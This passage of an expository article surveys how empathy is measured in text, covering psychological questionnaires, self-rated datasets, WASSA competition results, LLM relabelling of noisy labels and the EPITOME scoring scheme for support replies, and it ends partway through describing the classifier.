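# Measuring empathy in text by computer: scales, training data and the limits of empathy scores as training targets

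## What is empathy, and how do psychologists measure it?

Empathy, loosely defined, is understanding or sharing what another person feels. Psychologists have built tests of it since the 1940s, most of them questionnaires. Computer scientists began much later, and they try to measure empathy in writing. They collect messages, give each an empathy score, and train a model to predict the scores of new messages. Hasan, Hossain and colleagues (2023), in *Empathy Detection from Text, Audiovisual, Audio or Physiological Signals*, a review since extended to May 2025, counted 82 studies of automatic empathy detection, 57 of which used text. Researchers hope to use such scores to study support forums, train counsellors and build chatbots that respond better to people in distress. Most of this work borrows its terms from psychology, and some of it borrows whole questionnaires, so it inherits psychologists'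 unresolved disagreement about what "empathy" means.

### Two replies to one message

Suppose someone writes on a support forum: "We moved my dad into a care home on Saturday. Everyone says it was the right thing. I still drove to his house after work yesterday." One person answers, "I'm so sorry, this sounds incredibly hard. Sending you love, you're not alone." Another answers, "They all agree it was right, and you still ended up outside an empty house." Which reply is more empathic?

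The first reply is warm, but would fit a divorce or a failed exam equally well. The second contains no kind words, but its writer has read the message closely and picked out the part that hurts. A reasonable reader could choose either, depending on which part of empathy they have in mind. Emotional empathy is feeling something in response to another person's feelings, while cognitive empathy is understanding those feelings and the situation behind them. The first supporter (the person who replies) offers the seeker (the person who asked for support) a good deal of emotional empathy but hardly any cognitive empathy.

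There is decent evidence that the cognitive and emotional halves of empathy are separate capacities. In *Empathy: A Review of the Concept*, Cuff, Brown and colleagues (2014) cite research in which autistic people often have trouble with the cognitive side but have about average emotional responses, while psychopathic people show the opposite pattern. The two halves still affect each other, since deliberately imagining someone's situation can change what one feels about it. Cuff and colleagues also point out that a psychopath can use a good grasp of a victim's emotions to manipulate them.

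Readers also can't tell from the text what either supporter felt. The first reply may have come from someone in tears, or from someone who pastes the same lines under every post. The psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard gave the standard account of this gap between what a supporter feels and what the text shows, first in *The empathy cycle* (1981) and again in *The Phases and Focus of Empathy* (1993). He treated empathy as a process between two people. It begins when person A attends closely to person B, who is expressing something. In phase 1, B's experience becomes vivid to A. In phase 2, A shows this to B, in words or otherwise. In phase 3, B takes it in and feels understood. B then usually goes on talking, which gives A some clue about whether B felt understood, and the cycle starts again.

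The three phases correspond to what text researchers now call felt empathy (what the writer experiences towards the other person), expressed empathy (what the text communicates) and perceived empathy (how far the recipient feels heard and understood). In psychotherapy research, Greenberg, Watson and colleagues (2001) likewise use "expressed empathy" for the observer's view and "received empathy" for the client's. The correspondence is imperfect because Barrett-Lennard counted a response as phase 2 only if real resonance lay behind it. In his view, a listener who mirrors back the other person's words in a concerned manner without feeling that resonance has expressed no empathy. Someone scoring a text has only the words, so they cannot check whether the writer felt it.

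Barrett-Lennard also stressed that one phase can succeed while the next fails. A therapist may resonate strongly but hesitate to interrupt, or may not find the words. The client may mishear a good response, or be too anxious to take it in. He expected phase 3 to be the most directly related to whether the client benefits, because the earlier phases can only work through it. He even argued that a very close correlation between measures of different phases would be a reason to doubt the measures.

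### Who answers, and about whom

Five instruments from psychology stand behind most attempts to score text. They differ most in whose judgement they record.

| Instrument | Who answers | About whom | Kind of empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal Reactivity Index | Any respondent | Themselves, in general | Felt |
| Toronto Empathy Questionnaire | Any respondent | Themselves, in general | Felt |
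| Batson's scale | Someone who has just learned of another's trouble | Themselves, at that moment | Felt |
| Truax and Carkhuff's scale | A trained judge | A therapist, from a recorded session | Expressed |
| Barrett-Lennard's Relationship Inventory (client form) | The client | The therapist | Perceived |

Mark Davis designed the first of these because earlier questionnaires added cognitive and emotional items into a single total, which hid what each contributed. *A Multidimensional Approach to Individual Differences in Empathy* (Davis, 1980) presents 28 statements, in four subscales of seven, that respondents rate from 0 ("does not describe me well") to 4 ("describes me very well"). Perspective taking is the habit of seeing things from other people's point of view, and fantasy is identification with characters in books and films. The other two subscales concern emotional reactions. Empathic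 concern is a warm, compassionate feeling for someone who is suffering ("I often have tender, concerned feelings for people less fortunate than me"). Personal distress is the observer's self-focused upset ("I tend to lose control during emergencies").

Davis gave the final version to more than 1,100 students and found almost no correlation between the two emotional subscales, empathic concern and personal distress (0.11 among men and 0.01 among women). Students who felt tenderly towards people in trouble were about as likely as others to panic at the sight of them. Students who scored higher on perspective taking tended to score somewhat higher on empathic concern (0.33 among men and 0.30 among women) and somewhat lower on personal distress (−0.16 and −0.29). A single total score for empathy would not show these differences between the subscales.

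In *The Toronto Empathy Questionnaire*, Spreng, McKinnon and colleagues (2009) instead looked for what existing questionnaires had in common. They gave 142 items, most of them from earlier instruments, to 200 undergraduates. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of items that rise and fall together, and forced it to produce a single factor. They kept sixteen items, and respondents rate how often each applies to them, from never to always. The questionnaire reflects emotion much more strongly than understanding. Its total score correlated at 0.74 with Davis's empathic concern and at only 0.35 with his perspective taking, so a person who understands others well without feeling much would tend to get an unremarkable score.

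Both questionnaires measure a trait, which stays fairly stable over time. Daniel Batson's scale from 1987 measures a state. Respondents rate how strongly they feel certain emotions just after learning of someone's misfortune. Some of these emotions indicate empathic concern and others personal distress. Researchers have since used the ratings to label essays. Heyers, Schrödter and colleagues (2025), in *(State) empathy*, describe trait empathy as a person's overall capacity and state empathy as the expression of that capacity in a given situation. They criticise standard measures for sometimes failing to separate the two, which leaves it unclear whether a low score reflects the person or the circumstances. Circumstances can matter a great deal. Cuff and colleagues cite a study in which violent men were worse at inferring the thoughts and feelings of their own wives than those of women they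 did not know. The distinction also matters for labelling text, because a trait score describes the writer and would give the same label to a careful letter and a careless one by the same person.

The last two instruments come from psychotherapy. Charles Truax and Robert Carkhuff used trained judges to rate the "accurate empathy" of a therapist's responses in recorded sessions. Annotators who score online replies are in much the same position as these judges, including those who worked on EPITOME, a 2020 scoring framework. With Barrett-Lennard's inventory, clients rate the therapist's empathy instead. By his account, the judges' ratings have usually correlated only weakly with the clients', and sometimes not at all, while therapists' ratings of their own empathy have correlated little better with their clients' ratings. He had a stake in the comparison because one of the two instruments was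 his, but he drew the figures partly from other researchers' reviews. He also argued that his inventory was too reliable for measurement error to explain the mismatch.

### Reliability and construct validity

A measure is reliable to the degree that different judges, occasions or sets of items give similar results. It has construct validity to the degree that it captures the concept in its name. A measure can be very reliable and have very little construct validity, as a made-up example shows. Two judges score five replies for empathy from 1 to 5, and each recipient separately rates how well understood the reply made them feel.

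| Reply | Judge A | Judge B | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The judges' scores correlate with each other at 0.9, where 1 is a perfect relation and 0 is none, which most researchers would consider good agreement. But Judge A's scores correlate with the recipients' at 0, and Judge B's at −0.1. The mismatch comes from reply 1, which both judges put last and its recipient rated at the top of the scale. The line about the empty house may explain the difference. Without reply 1, Judge A's scores would correlate perfectly with the recipients'. Adding more judges who think like these two would raise the reliability further but wouldn't bring the judges' scores closer to the recipients'.

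This makes the judges' scale invalid as a measure of perceived empathy. It might still be a valid measure of expressed empathy, in which case the table would illustrate the mismatch between phases that Barrett-Lennard described. We can't judge its validity from the numbers alone, because validity depends on what the scale is meant to measure.

The usual reliability figure for questionnaires is Cronbach's alpha, which rises when the items correlate more strongly with one another or when there are more of them. In its standardised form, for *k* items with an average correlation of *r*, alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Seven items with an average correlation of 0.25 therefore give 1.75 / 2.5 = 0.70, the bottom of the range Davis found for his final subscales (0.70 to 0.78). The Toronto questionnaire's alpha is higher, at 0.85, because it has more items. With sixteen items, an average correlation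 of about 0.26 is enough to give that figure, so the Toronto items correlate no more strongly with one another than Davis's do.

Evidence of validity is harder to find. de Lima and Osório (2021), in *Empathy*, reviewed 50 studies of 23 instruments for the general population, 21 of which were self-report scales. For the three most studied, including Davis's, pooled alphas ranged from 0.61 to 0.86. Correlations with other measures of empathy and related concepts ranged only from 0.27 to 0.45, and two measures that correlate at 0.45 share about a fifth of their variance. These correlations may be overestimates, since the reviewers took the largest one whenever a study reported several. They could not name a gold standard. This matters for anyone who trains a model on such scores, because even a model that predicts a questionnaire's scores perfectly is no more valid than the questionnaire.

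### Why recognising an emotion is not yet empathy

Text research borrows from theories of emotion as well as scales of empathy, and most of its labels come from three families of theory. The first treats emotions as a small set of basic categories. Paul Ekman's best-known list has six: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Robert Plutchik proposed eight, arranged in opposing pairs such as joy and sadness, which vary in intensity and blend into more complex emotions. Annotators using this approach pick an emotion word for each text. The second family instead places emotions on continuous dimensions, usually valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how activated or calm the person is). Fear and anger lie close together on these dimensions because both are unpleasant and high in arousal, although they call for quite different replies.

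The third family, appraisal theory, starts from how a person evaluates a situation. *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that Joshua Wondra and Phoebe Ellsworth applied to empathy in 2015. It has six appraisals: how pleasant the situation is, how much effort it will take, how much control the person has over it, who is responsible for it, how surprising it is, and how certain its outcome is. An observer empathises to the extent that they appraise the situation as the other person does.

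The message about the care home shows what this adds. An annotator using Ekman's list would probably label it sadness, and one using two dimensions would mark it as unpleasant and fairly subdued. Both labels would fit a death in the family equally well. The writer's responsibility for the decision sets this message apart. The phrase "we moved my dad", followed by other people's assurances that the decision was right, reads like guilt. The second supporter seems to have noticed this, while the first may have noticed only that the seeker was sad.

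Recognising the seeker's emotion, even perfectly, is only part of empathy, since a person can also recognise fear in order to exploit it. Emotion detection concerns one person's state, whereas Hasan and colleagues describe empathy detection as concerning how a second person responds to that state. Researchers who study text have nonetheless tended to treat emotion recognition as a stand-in for empathy, calling a system empathetic when it identifies the user's emotion and answers in a matching tone. When Lahnala and colleagues sorted 48 papers by how they defined empathy, 28 gave either no definition or a vague one. In 19 of the 48, the evaluation was a single label or rating that covered only emotional empathy, on which a warm, generic reply is almost certain to score well.

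### The dispute over the word

Psychologists disagree about how to define empathy. Cuff and colleagues collected 43 definitions and found that they differ on eight themes, including whether empathy is a trait or a state and whether it includes behaviour. They classed eight definitions as purely emotional, six as purely cognitive and seventeen as both. They define empathy as an emotional response similar to what one perceives and understands the other person to feel, together with the recognition that the emotion's source is outside oneself.

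This definition causes problems for measuring empathy in text. Cuff and colleagues deliberately exclude behaviour, so a reply, which is behaviour, could at most be evidence of empathy. They would also prefer another name for understanding that involves no feeling. They separate empathy, feeling *as* another person does, from sympathy, feeling *for* them, and criticise definitions that merge the two, including Batson's 1987 definition, which mentions "sympathy, compassion, softheartedness, and tenderness". By their definition, the best-known state measure of empathy, Batson's, largely measures sympathy.

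In *Are we really measuring empathy?*, Coll, Viding and colleagues (2017) argue that if empathy is the sharing of another person's emotional state, it depends on several earlier steps, so saying that someone lacks empathy does not identify which step failed. Someone who mistakes another person's grief for anger, and so feels angry, can share emotions but has misidentified this one. Coll and colleagues propose measuring the two abilities separately, as "emotion identification" and "affect sharing".

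In *Empathy present and future*, Hall and Schwartz (2019) suggest that researchers replace the word "empathy" with a narrower term wherever one will do. Their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes an analysis of more than 400 articles published between 2001 and 2017. Almost half the time, an author's definition of empathy did not fully match what the author then measured. Most self-report questionnaires do not use the word "empathy" in their items; researchers apply it when they add up the scores. Hall has since called the term "just too vague".

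Spreng and colleagues, on the other side, compare their single factor to the general factor in intelligence research, which proved useful without displacing narrower abilities. The hope is reasonable, but their own data give it little support. The first factor accounted for under 14 per cent of the variance in the 142 items, and 40 more passed the conventional threshold for retaining a factor. Given this, Davis's near-zero correlation between concern and distress, and the weak agreement between judges and clients, the case for narrower terms looks stronger. In those terms, the warm reply expresses more concern and the plain one more understanding. Only the seeker can say which reply would leave them feeling better understood, which is a question of perceived empathy.

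## Can a model tell from a text how much empathy its writer felt?

The most direct way to measure how much empathy a writer felt is to ask the writer. Buechel, Buffone and colleagues did this in *Modeling Empathy and Distress in Reaction to News Stories* (2018) and released the first public dataset that pairs texts with their writers' own empathy ratings. Earlier studies of text had relied on outside judges, whom Buechel and colleagues considered a weak source of ground truth (the answers used to train and test a model). Models trained on this dataset and its successors predict the writers' ratings well above chance. They are still often wrong, and it is hard to tell how much of the error comes from the models and how much from the ratings.

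### How a questionnaire became a label

Two psychology undergraduates collected 418 articles from popular news sites, choosing stories likely to evoke empathy. Buechel and colleagues then recruited readers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and 403 people completed the survey for four dollars each. Each person read five articles picked at random and, after each one, used Batson's scale to rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they felt each of fourteen emotions. The empathy score was the average rating of the six emotions that indicate empathic concern (warm, tender, sympathetic, softhearted, moved, compassionate), and the distress score was the average of the eight that indicate personal distress (worried, upset, troubled, perturbed, grieved, disturbed, alarmed, distressed).

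Participants gave their ratings first, then wrote 300 to 800 characters about the article, as they might to a friend or in a post to a group of friends. The researchers read every message and removed the 155 from 31 people who had not followed the instructions, for instance by copying the article, which left 1,860 messages.

"Empathy" in this dataset therefore means empathic concern, which Cuff and colleagues would call sympathy. It does not include understanding. One participant wrote kindly about a couple's separation and scored 4.8 for empathy and 3.1 for distress. Another, writing about the murder of two women, said no place in the world felt safe for a woman and scored 4.0 for empathy and 5.5 for distress.

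The scores for concern and distress correlated at 0.451. Davis found almost no correlation between his subscales for the two, but he was measuring traits. A gruesome story can raise both feelings in the same reader at once.

Asking for the ratings first prevents the act of writing from changing them. However, it may have influenced what people wrote, since someone who has just ticked "moved" and "compassionate" has those words in mind. The link between rating and text could therefore be somewhat stronger here than in messages people write unprompted.

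### What a correlation of 0.404 amounts to

Buechel and colleagues trained three kinds of model to predict the scores from the messages. The best was a convolutional neural network, which detects patterns in sequences of up to three words. On messages held out from training, its predictions correlated at 0.404 with the writers' empathy ratings and at 0.444 with their distress ratings. A linear regression that ignored word order reached 0.385 for empathy, so most of the network's accuracy came from the choice of words.

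Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained. The best model explained about 16 per cent of the variance in empathy ratings (0.404² = 0.163). For distress, the share was about 20 per cent. Some of this predictive power may have little to do with individual writers. Each article drew between four and five messages on average, and a model can improve its predictions by learning which kinds of story move people, without learning to tell which readers were moved.

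Inconsistency between the scale's items accounts for very little of the other 84 per cent of the variance. Buechel and colleagues estimated the scale's reliability by splitting the items at random into two halves, averaging each half, and correlating the two averages. Over 100 random splits, the mean correlation was 0.875 for empathy and 0.924 for distress. Nothing can predict random noise, so no model's predictions should correlate with a score more strongly than the square root of the score's reliability. For empathy that ceiling is √0.875 = 0.935. (The true ceiling is a little higher, because a full scale is more reliable than half of one. The standard correction gives a reliability of 0.933 and a ceiling of 0.966.) Dividing the model's correlation of 0.404 by 0.935 gives 0.432, an estimate of its correlation with noise-free ratings. That would still explain only 19 per cent of the variance.

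### Consistent answers can still be careless

Split-half reliability detects only noise that makes a person's answers disagree with one another. It misses a hurried participant who ticks 4 for every item, because those answers are perfectly consistent.

Suppose that four-fifths of participants answer honestly and the two halves of their ratings correlate at 0.85. The other fifth pick a number at random and tick it for every item. If the careless scores have the same average and spread as the honest ones, the overall split-half correlation rises to 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.88, which makes the scale appear more reliable. But a model that correlates at 0.5 with the honest ratings correlates at only 0.4 with the full set. The manual review would not have caught the careless participants if they wrote sensible messages.

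Buechel and colleagues acknowledge a problem that affects even honest ratings. Each score reflects one person's feelings, while most text datasets average the judgements of several annotators. One writer may reserve 7 for a death in the family while another gives 7 to any sad story. Averaging over people cancels much of this difference. If single annotators correlate with each other at 0.4, the average of ten has a reliability of (10 × 0.4) / (1 + 9 × 0.4) = 0.87. But only one person had the feeling being rated, so this averaging isn't possible here. Buechel and colleagues hoped to compensate by using several items per scale. This helps with stray answers to single items, but a habit of giving high ratings affects all six items alike. Comparing each writer's five ratings with one another would do more to remove the effect of that habit.

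### Word lists, Reddit posts and films

In *Learning Word Ratings for Empathy and Distress from Document-Level User Responses*, Sedoc, Buechel and colleagues (2019) used the same ratings to score single words. They point out that Batson's own emotion words would make a poor word list, because people rarely write "perturbed", and "warm" and "tender" often have nothing to do with empathy. They instead trained a neural network to predict a message's rating from the average of its word vectors (lists of numbers that represent each word's typical use). They then gave the trained network one word's vector at a time and took its output as that word's rating. This works for any word that has a vector, including words that never occur in the 1,860 messages.

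No one had human empathy ratings for single words, so the researchers could not check the lexicon directly. They instead tested the method on other emotional qualities of words, where it did much better than simpler methods such as averaging the ratings of all messages that contain a word. With a word list, anyone can see which words produced a score, but a word gets the same rating in every sentence, so "sorry" counts toward empathy even in "I'm not sorry for him".

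In *The Language of Situational Empathy*, Zhou and colleagues (2021) studied situational empathy, another name for state empathy. They collected about 4,000 written reactions to stories, each with an empathy label, trained models guided by psychological theory, and published their own word list. When they applied the models to Reddit posts and film transcripts, the results matched what earlier theory predicted. This is weaker evidence than a match with self-ratings, since a model of warm language in general might produce the same pattern. Film characters also have no feelings to report, so on film transcripts the models can at best measure expressed empathy, even though they were trained on labels of a reader's immediate response.

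### Four years of competitions

From 2021 to 2024, WASSA, a yearly workshop on sentiment analysis, ran competitions in which teams predicted Batson scores from essays like those of 2018. For the first, another 161 people wrote about the same articles, which brought the total to 2,655 essays (Tafreshi, De Clercq and colleagues, 2021, *WASSA 2021 Shared Task*). The split-half reliabilities hardly changed (0.872 and 0.928). The 2022 competition reused these essays (Barriere, Tafreshi and colleagues, 2022, *WASSA 2022 Shared Task*). The 2023 and 2024 competitions used newer essays about 100 of the articles (Barriere, Sedoc and colleagues, 2023, *Findings of WASSA 2023 Shared Task on Empathy, Emotion and Personality Detection*; Giorgi, Sedoc and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of WASSA 2024 Shared Task on Empathy and Personality Detection*). The table gives correlations with self-rated empathy.

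| Year | Test essays | Best team | Organisers' own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 525 | 0.558 | – |
| 2022 | 525 | 0.541 | – |
| 2023 | 100 | 0.415 | 0.536 |
| 2024 | 83 | 0.523 | 0.629 |

The essays were different in 2023, so that year's drop doesn't show that the methods got worse. In both later years, the organisers took an ordinary version of RoBERTa, a fairly small language model from 2019, and trained it further on essays from several years. It beat every team. Giorgi and colleagues think the extra essays explain its lead.

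Small test sets make the later figures imprecise. With 83 essays, a correlation of 0.629 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.74. A fairly good correlation also allows large errors on single essays. The 2021 team with the best average score over empathy and distress missed the writer's empathy rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, by more than two points on nearly a quarter of the essays.

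Tafreshi and colleagues examined that team's largest errors. One writer had given an essay the lowest possible empathy rating, while the model predicted more than 5. The researchers first thought the label was wrong, but on rereading they decided that this was a rare case of high distress with very low empathy. They may be right, but their reading can't be checked because each essay has only one rating.

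The 2024 competition also let teams predict other people's ratings. After writing their essays, participants discussed the article in pairs or with a chatbot, and outside annotators rated the empathy of each turn. The organisers' model made predictions that correlated at 0.694 with those ratings, somewhat better than its 0.629 for the writers' self-ratings. Participants also rated how much empathy their partner had shown towards the victim in the article. The best team's predictions of these ratings had a correlation of only 0.193, which was not statistically significant. The results are only roughly comparable because the texts and sample sizes differed, but they fit the idea that ratings from outsiders who judge the words are easier for a model to predict than ratings from people who took part.

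### Overruling the writer

If many self-ratings are careless, correcting them should produce better models. Hasan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro*, tried this with two large language models, Llama 3 and GPT-4. They found that some writers' scores in the 2024 data differed sharply from Llama's. One essay begins with "my heart just breaks for the people that are affected by this", yet its writer's empathy score was 1.0, while Llama gave it 6.4. Another essay drily lists the facts of a mining disaster, and its writer scored 7.0 where Llama gave 1.83. Each writer's score is an average of six items, so a score of exactly 1 or 7 means the writer gave the same extreme answer to all six.

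Hasan and colleagues had the language models rate each training essay on Batson's six emotions. They replaced the writer's score with the resulting score wherever the two differed by more than a set threshold, then trained RoBERTa on the mixture. They did not change the test essays' labels. With training essays from two datasets and a threshold of four points, the median correlation over five training runs rose from 0.536 to 0.589. When they replaced every label that differed at all, it fell to 0.483. The writers' own ratings evidently contain useful information, and the benefit comes from replacing only those that differ most from the models' ratings.

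The headline result is a correlation of 0.648, which explains 42 per cent of the variance. This was the best of five runs, and the median for the same set-up was 0.548. With 83 essays, 0.648 is also too close to the organisers' 0.629 to be a clear improvement.

A second method from the same group keeps all the original labels. In *UPLME*, Hasan, Hossain and colleagues (2025) trained RoBERTa to produce two numbers for each essay, a predicted rating *ŷ* and a variance *σ*² for how uncertain that rating is. For a writer's rating *y*, the core of the training penalty is log *σ*² + (*y* − *ŷ*)²/*σ*². A large variance reduces the second term but increases the first, so it lowers the total only on essays whose ratings are hard to predict. Those essays then have less influence on training. The method reached 0.580 on the 525 essays from 2021, up from 0.558, and 0.634 on the 83 from 2024.

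Both methods treat a mismatch between rating and text as a sign of error, which it often will be. But a mismatch would also occur when someone feels a great deal and writes flatly, or feels nothing and writes what the occasion seems to demand. The person who wrote that their heart "just breaks" may have misread the scale, or may have used a stock phrase about a war they no longer felt anything about.

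The evidence that Hasan and colleagues offer for the corrected labels doesn't settle whether a model can tell how much empathy a writer felt. Llama and GPT-4 agreed closely with each other (0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement) and poorly with the writers (0.27 and 0.19). But both models had only the text, so they could agree about what it expresses and both be wrong about what the writer felt. The researchers also asked three co-authors to choose between the writer's label and the language model's for the 20 essays where the two differed most, without telling them which was which. The majority preferred the language model's label in 18 cases, but they had been told to pick the score that best reflected the empathy *expressed* in the essay. The improved predictions on untouched test labels are better evidence that some of the discarded ratings were noise. Beyond some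 point, though, correcting the labels turns a measure of felt empathy into a measure of expressed empathy.

### Feeling it and writing it

How far apart can the two be? Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, had 968 people each hold three text conversations with a language model that played someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job. Participants first filled in two self-report measures of trait empathy. Other language models then judged their messages on six behaviours. Validating emotions, showing understanding and encouraging the other person to say more raised the score, while unsolicited advice, dismissing emotions and turning the conversation to oneself lowered it. (A separate group of 150 people, who compared pairs of conversations, largely agreed with the judges' ranking.)

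Trait empathy explained between 0.0 and 0.4 per cent of the variance in these scores, which corresponds to a correlation of at most about 0.06. Kumar and colleagues call this a "silent empathy effect", in which people feel empathy but struggle to express it. Short, personalised feedback from an AI coach raised the scores by about one standard deviation, although the coach taught only ways of responding and did not try to change what anyone felt.

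Self-reports may still be useful as labels for text. The two questionnaires measured traits, which other researchers have also found hard to read from writing. In *Recognizing Pathogenic Empathy in Social Media* (2017), Abdul-Mageed, Buffone and colleagues used Facebook posts to predict people's tendency to "catch" others' suffering. Their best correlation was 0.252, even with 2,405 users and hundreds of posts for most of them. It is easier to predict a person's momentary state from what they write at that moment. In the 2023 WASSA competition, the best team's average correlation was 0.154 for the four subscales of Davis's trait questionnaire and 0.418 for Batson's two state scores.

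Kumar and colleagues used something closer to a state measure. After each conversation, participants rated how far they agreed that "I empathized with my conversational partner's experiences and feelings". Their answers explained 0.1 per cent of the variance in the judges' scores. The judges rated only 9 per cent of participants as showing understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", while 87 per cent of participants rated themselves at that level. However, a single item answered after the conversation mixes what people felt with how well they think they did. The participants also knew that their partner was a language model playing a part, which may have changed what they felt.

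The task probably explains much of the gap between these near-zero figures and the 0.4 to 0.6 of the news essays. Buechel and colleagues asked people to share their thoughts and feelings with friends, so writers who felt moved had good reason to say so. A supporter is writing to the person in trouble, and may feel a great deal but express it as advice, which lowers the score. A model that predicts feelings from the essays could therefore fail on supportive replies, even if its training labels were perfect. Researchers could test this by having supporters fill in Batson's scale after reading a seeker's message but before answering it, then comparing the model's predictions with those ratings.

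## How is the empathy expressed in a reply scored?

Most researchers who study supportive messages score what the reply communicates, which any reader can inspect, rather than trying to recover what the supporter felt. Sharma, Miner and colleagues introduced the best-known scheme, EPITOME, in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020). The name is a loose acronym for empathy in text-based, asynchronous mental health support, where "asynchronous" means that people reply whenever they like. They also released a labelled dataset and a classifier that predicts the labels. Several studies still use the scheme, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

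### From therapy sessions to short replies

EPITOME combines parts of three older scales: Truax and Carkhuff's, Davis's questionnaire, and a 2002 scale for face-to-face therapy by Jeanne Watson and colleagues. Sharma and colleagues read Truax and Carkhuff's scale as covering only the cognitive side of empathy, Davis's as covering emotion and understanding but not asking questions, and Watson's as covering all three. People rate themselves on Davis's questionnaire, so it could not provide a way to score a reply.

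None of these scales suits a forum. A judge rating a recorded therapy session has a long conversation to assess and can hear the therapist's tone. A forum reply may be two sentences long, and the supporter may never write again. Sharma and colleagues therefore worked with clinical psychologists to define three dimensions that a reader can look for in a single written reply. The reader scores each dimension 0 if it is absent, 1 if weak and 2 if strong. Their example replies all answer the same post, "I am about to have an anxiety attack."

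| Dimension | What the reply does | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Expresses warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | Communicates an understanding of the seeker's feelings and experiences | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | Asks about feelings and experiences the post leaves out | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

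A reply scores 2 rather than 1 by being more explicit. Depending on the dimension, it names the supporter's emotion, the seeker's emotion or the particular feeling it asks about. A supporter can also earn a 2 for interpretations by describing a similar experience of their own. The definitions of the levels don't mention accuracy, although Truax and Carkhuff's judges were rating "accurate empathy". Annotators could see the seeker's post, so they may well have marked down obvious misreadings.

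A reply that only gives advice ("Try talking to friends") or facts ("mindful meditation overcomes anxiety") scores 0 on all three dimensions. Sharma and colleagues justify this by saying that it matches existing scales. It also follows from their definitions, since such a reply expresses no concern or understanding and contains no questions. Adding "I'm so sorry" before the advice would earn points. Good advice on its own gets the same score as an insult, even though someone on the edge of an anxiety attack might prefer the advice to sympathy.

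### One exchange, scored by hand

In the warm reply to the earlier message about the care home, "I'm so sorry" and "Sending you love" state the supporter's feelings outright, so emotional reactions get 2. Interpretations also get 2, because "This sounds incredibly hard" describes an experience the supporter has inferred, much as "This must be terrifying" does. "You're not alone" adds nothing to the interpretations score, because Sharma and colleagues list it among the phrases their classifier mistook for strong interpretations. The reply asks no question, so explorations get 0. Sharma and colleagues add the three levels, which gives this reply a total of 4 out of 6. The table compares it with three other replies to the same message.

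| Reply | Emotional reactions | Interpretations | Explorations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The warm reply | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| "They all agree it was right, and you still ended up outside an empty house." | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The same line, then "Is part of you wondering if you let him down?" | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| "Everything will be fine. I understand how you feel. What happened?" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

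The last reply combines the paper's own examples of weak empathy. It could go under almost any post, yet it scores higher than the line about the empty house. The first and third replies tie at 4, although one offers comfort and the other asks a rather uncomfortable question. The 27 possible combinations of levels produce only seven totals, and seven of those combinations add up to 3. Adding the levels also assumes that a point of warmth is worth the same as a point of understanding, which becomes a serious assumption once someone uses the total as a training reward.

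Keeping the three scores apart solves only part of the problem. "This sounds incredibly hard" and the line about the empty house both get 2 for interpretations, because the scale stops there. (A strict annotator might give the second a 1 for merely restating the facts, which would widen the gap in the wrong direction.)

### Eight crowdworkers and 10,143 replies

The dataset contains 10,143 pairs of a seeker's post and a supporter's reply. Of these, 7,062 come from TalkLife, a large peer-support network, and 3,081 from 55 mental health forums on Reddit. Sharma and colleagues expected poor results from quick, untrained crowdwork, so they hired eight people through Upwork, a freelancing site, and trained them. Trainees worked through ten examples with automatic feedback, discussed the instructions by phone, and labelled 20 pairs that the researchers checked by hand. The researchers let two candidates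 go at this stage and spot-checked the others' work later.

Annotators judged one dimension at a time and highlighted the words that justified each label (the rationale). In "That must be terrible! I'm here for you", the rationale for a strong interpretation is "That must be terrible". For interpretations, annotators also recorded how the reply showed understanding, for instance by paraphrasing the seeker, guessing at a feeling or describing a similar experience.

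To check reliability, Sharma and colleagues had each pair of annotators label more than 50 replies in common and calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreements and *p*ₑ the share expected by chance, then κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ). Suppose two annotators each find an exploration in 20 per cent of replies. If they labelled at random at those rates, they would agree on 68 per cent of replies (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree on 90 per cent, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69.

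EPITOME's annotators agreed with an average kappa of about 0.69, with 0.76 for explorations, 0.69 for emotional reactions and 0.61 for interpretations. These are good figures for a difficult task, since earlier studies of empathy in face-to-face therapy had reached about 0.60. But they cover only the replies that more than one person labelled. In the Reddit data that Sharma and colleagues published, each reply has one person's label.

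People without the same training agree less on some of these scores. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three communication experts rate 50 of the same Reddit pairs, using the same questions. They measured the experts' agreement with a weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement between 0 and 2 as worse than one between 1 and 2. The median across the three pairs of experts was 0.76 for explorations but only 0.29 for interpretations. It is easy to spot a question but harder to decide whether a sentence shows understanding, and the original annotators may have agreed on interpretations partly because they had learned the same conventions.

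### How the classifier reads a pair

The classifier uses two copies of RoBERTa, one for the seeker's post and one for the reply. Each copy turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a vector of 768 numbers that represents it in context. Before training the copies on labels, Sharma and colleagues trained them to predict hidden words in 6.4 million posts and 18 million replies from TalkLife.

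An attention step then brings the post's content into the representation of the reply. Write *S* for the post's vectors, one row per token, and *R* for the reply's. The step calculates

*A* = softmax(*RS*ᵀ / √768) *S*

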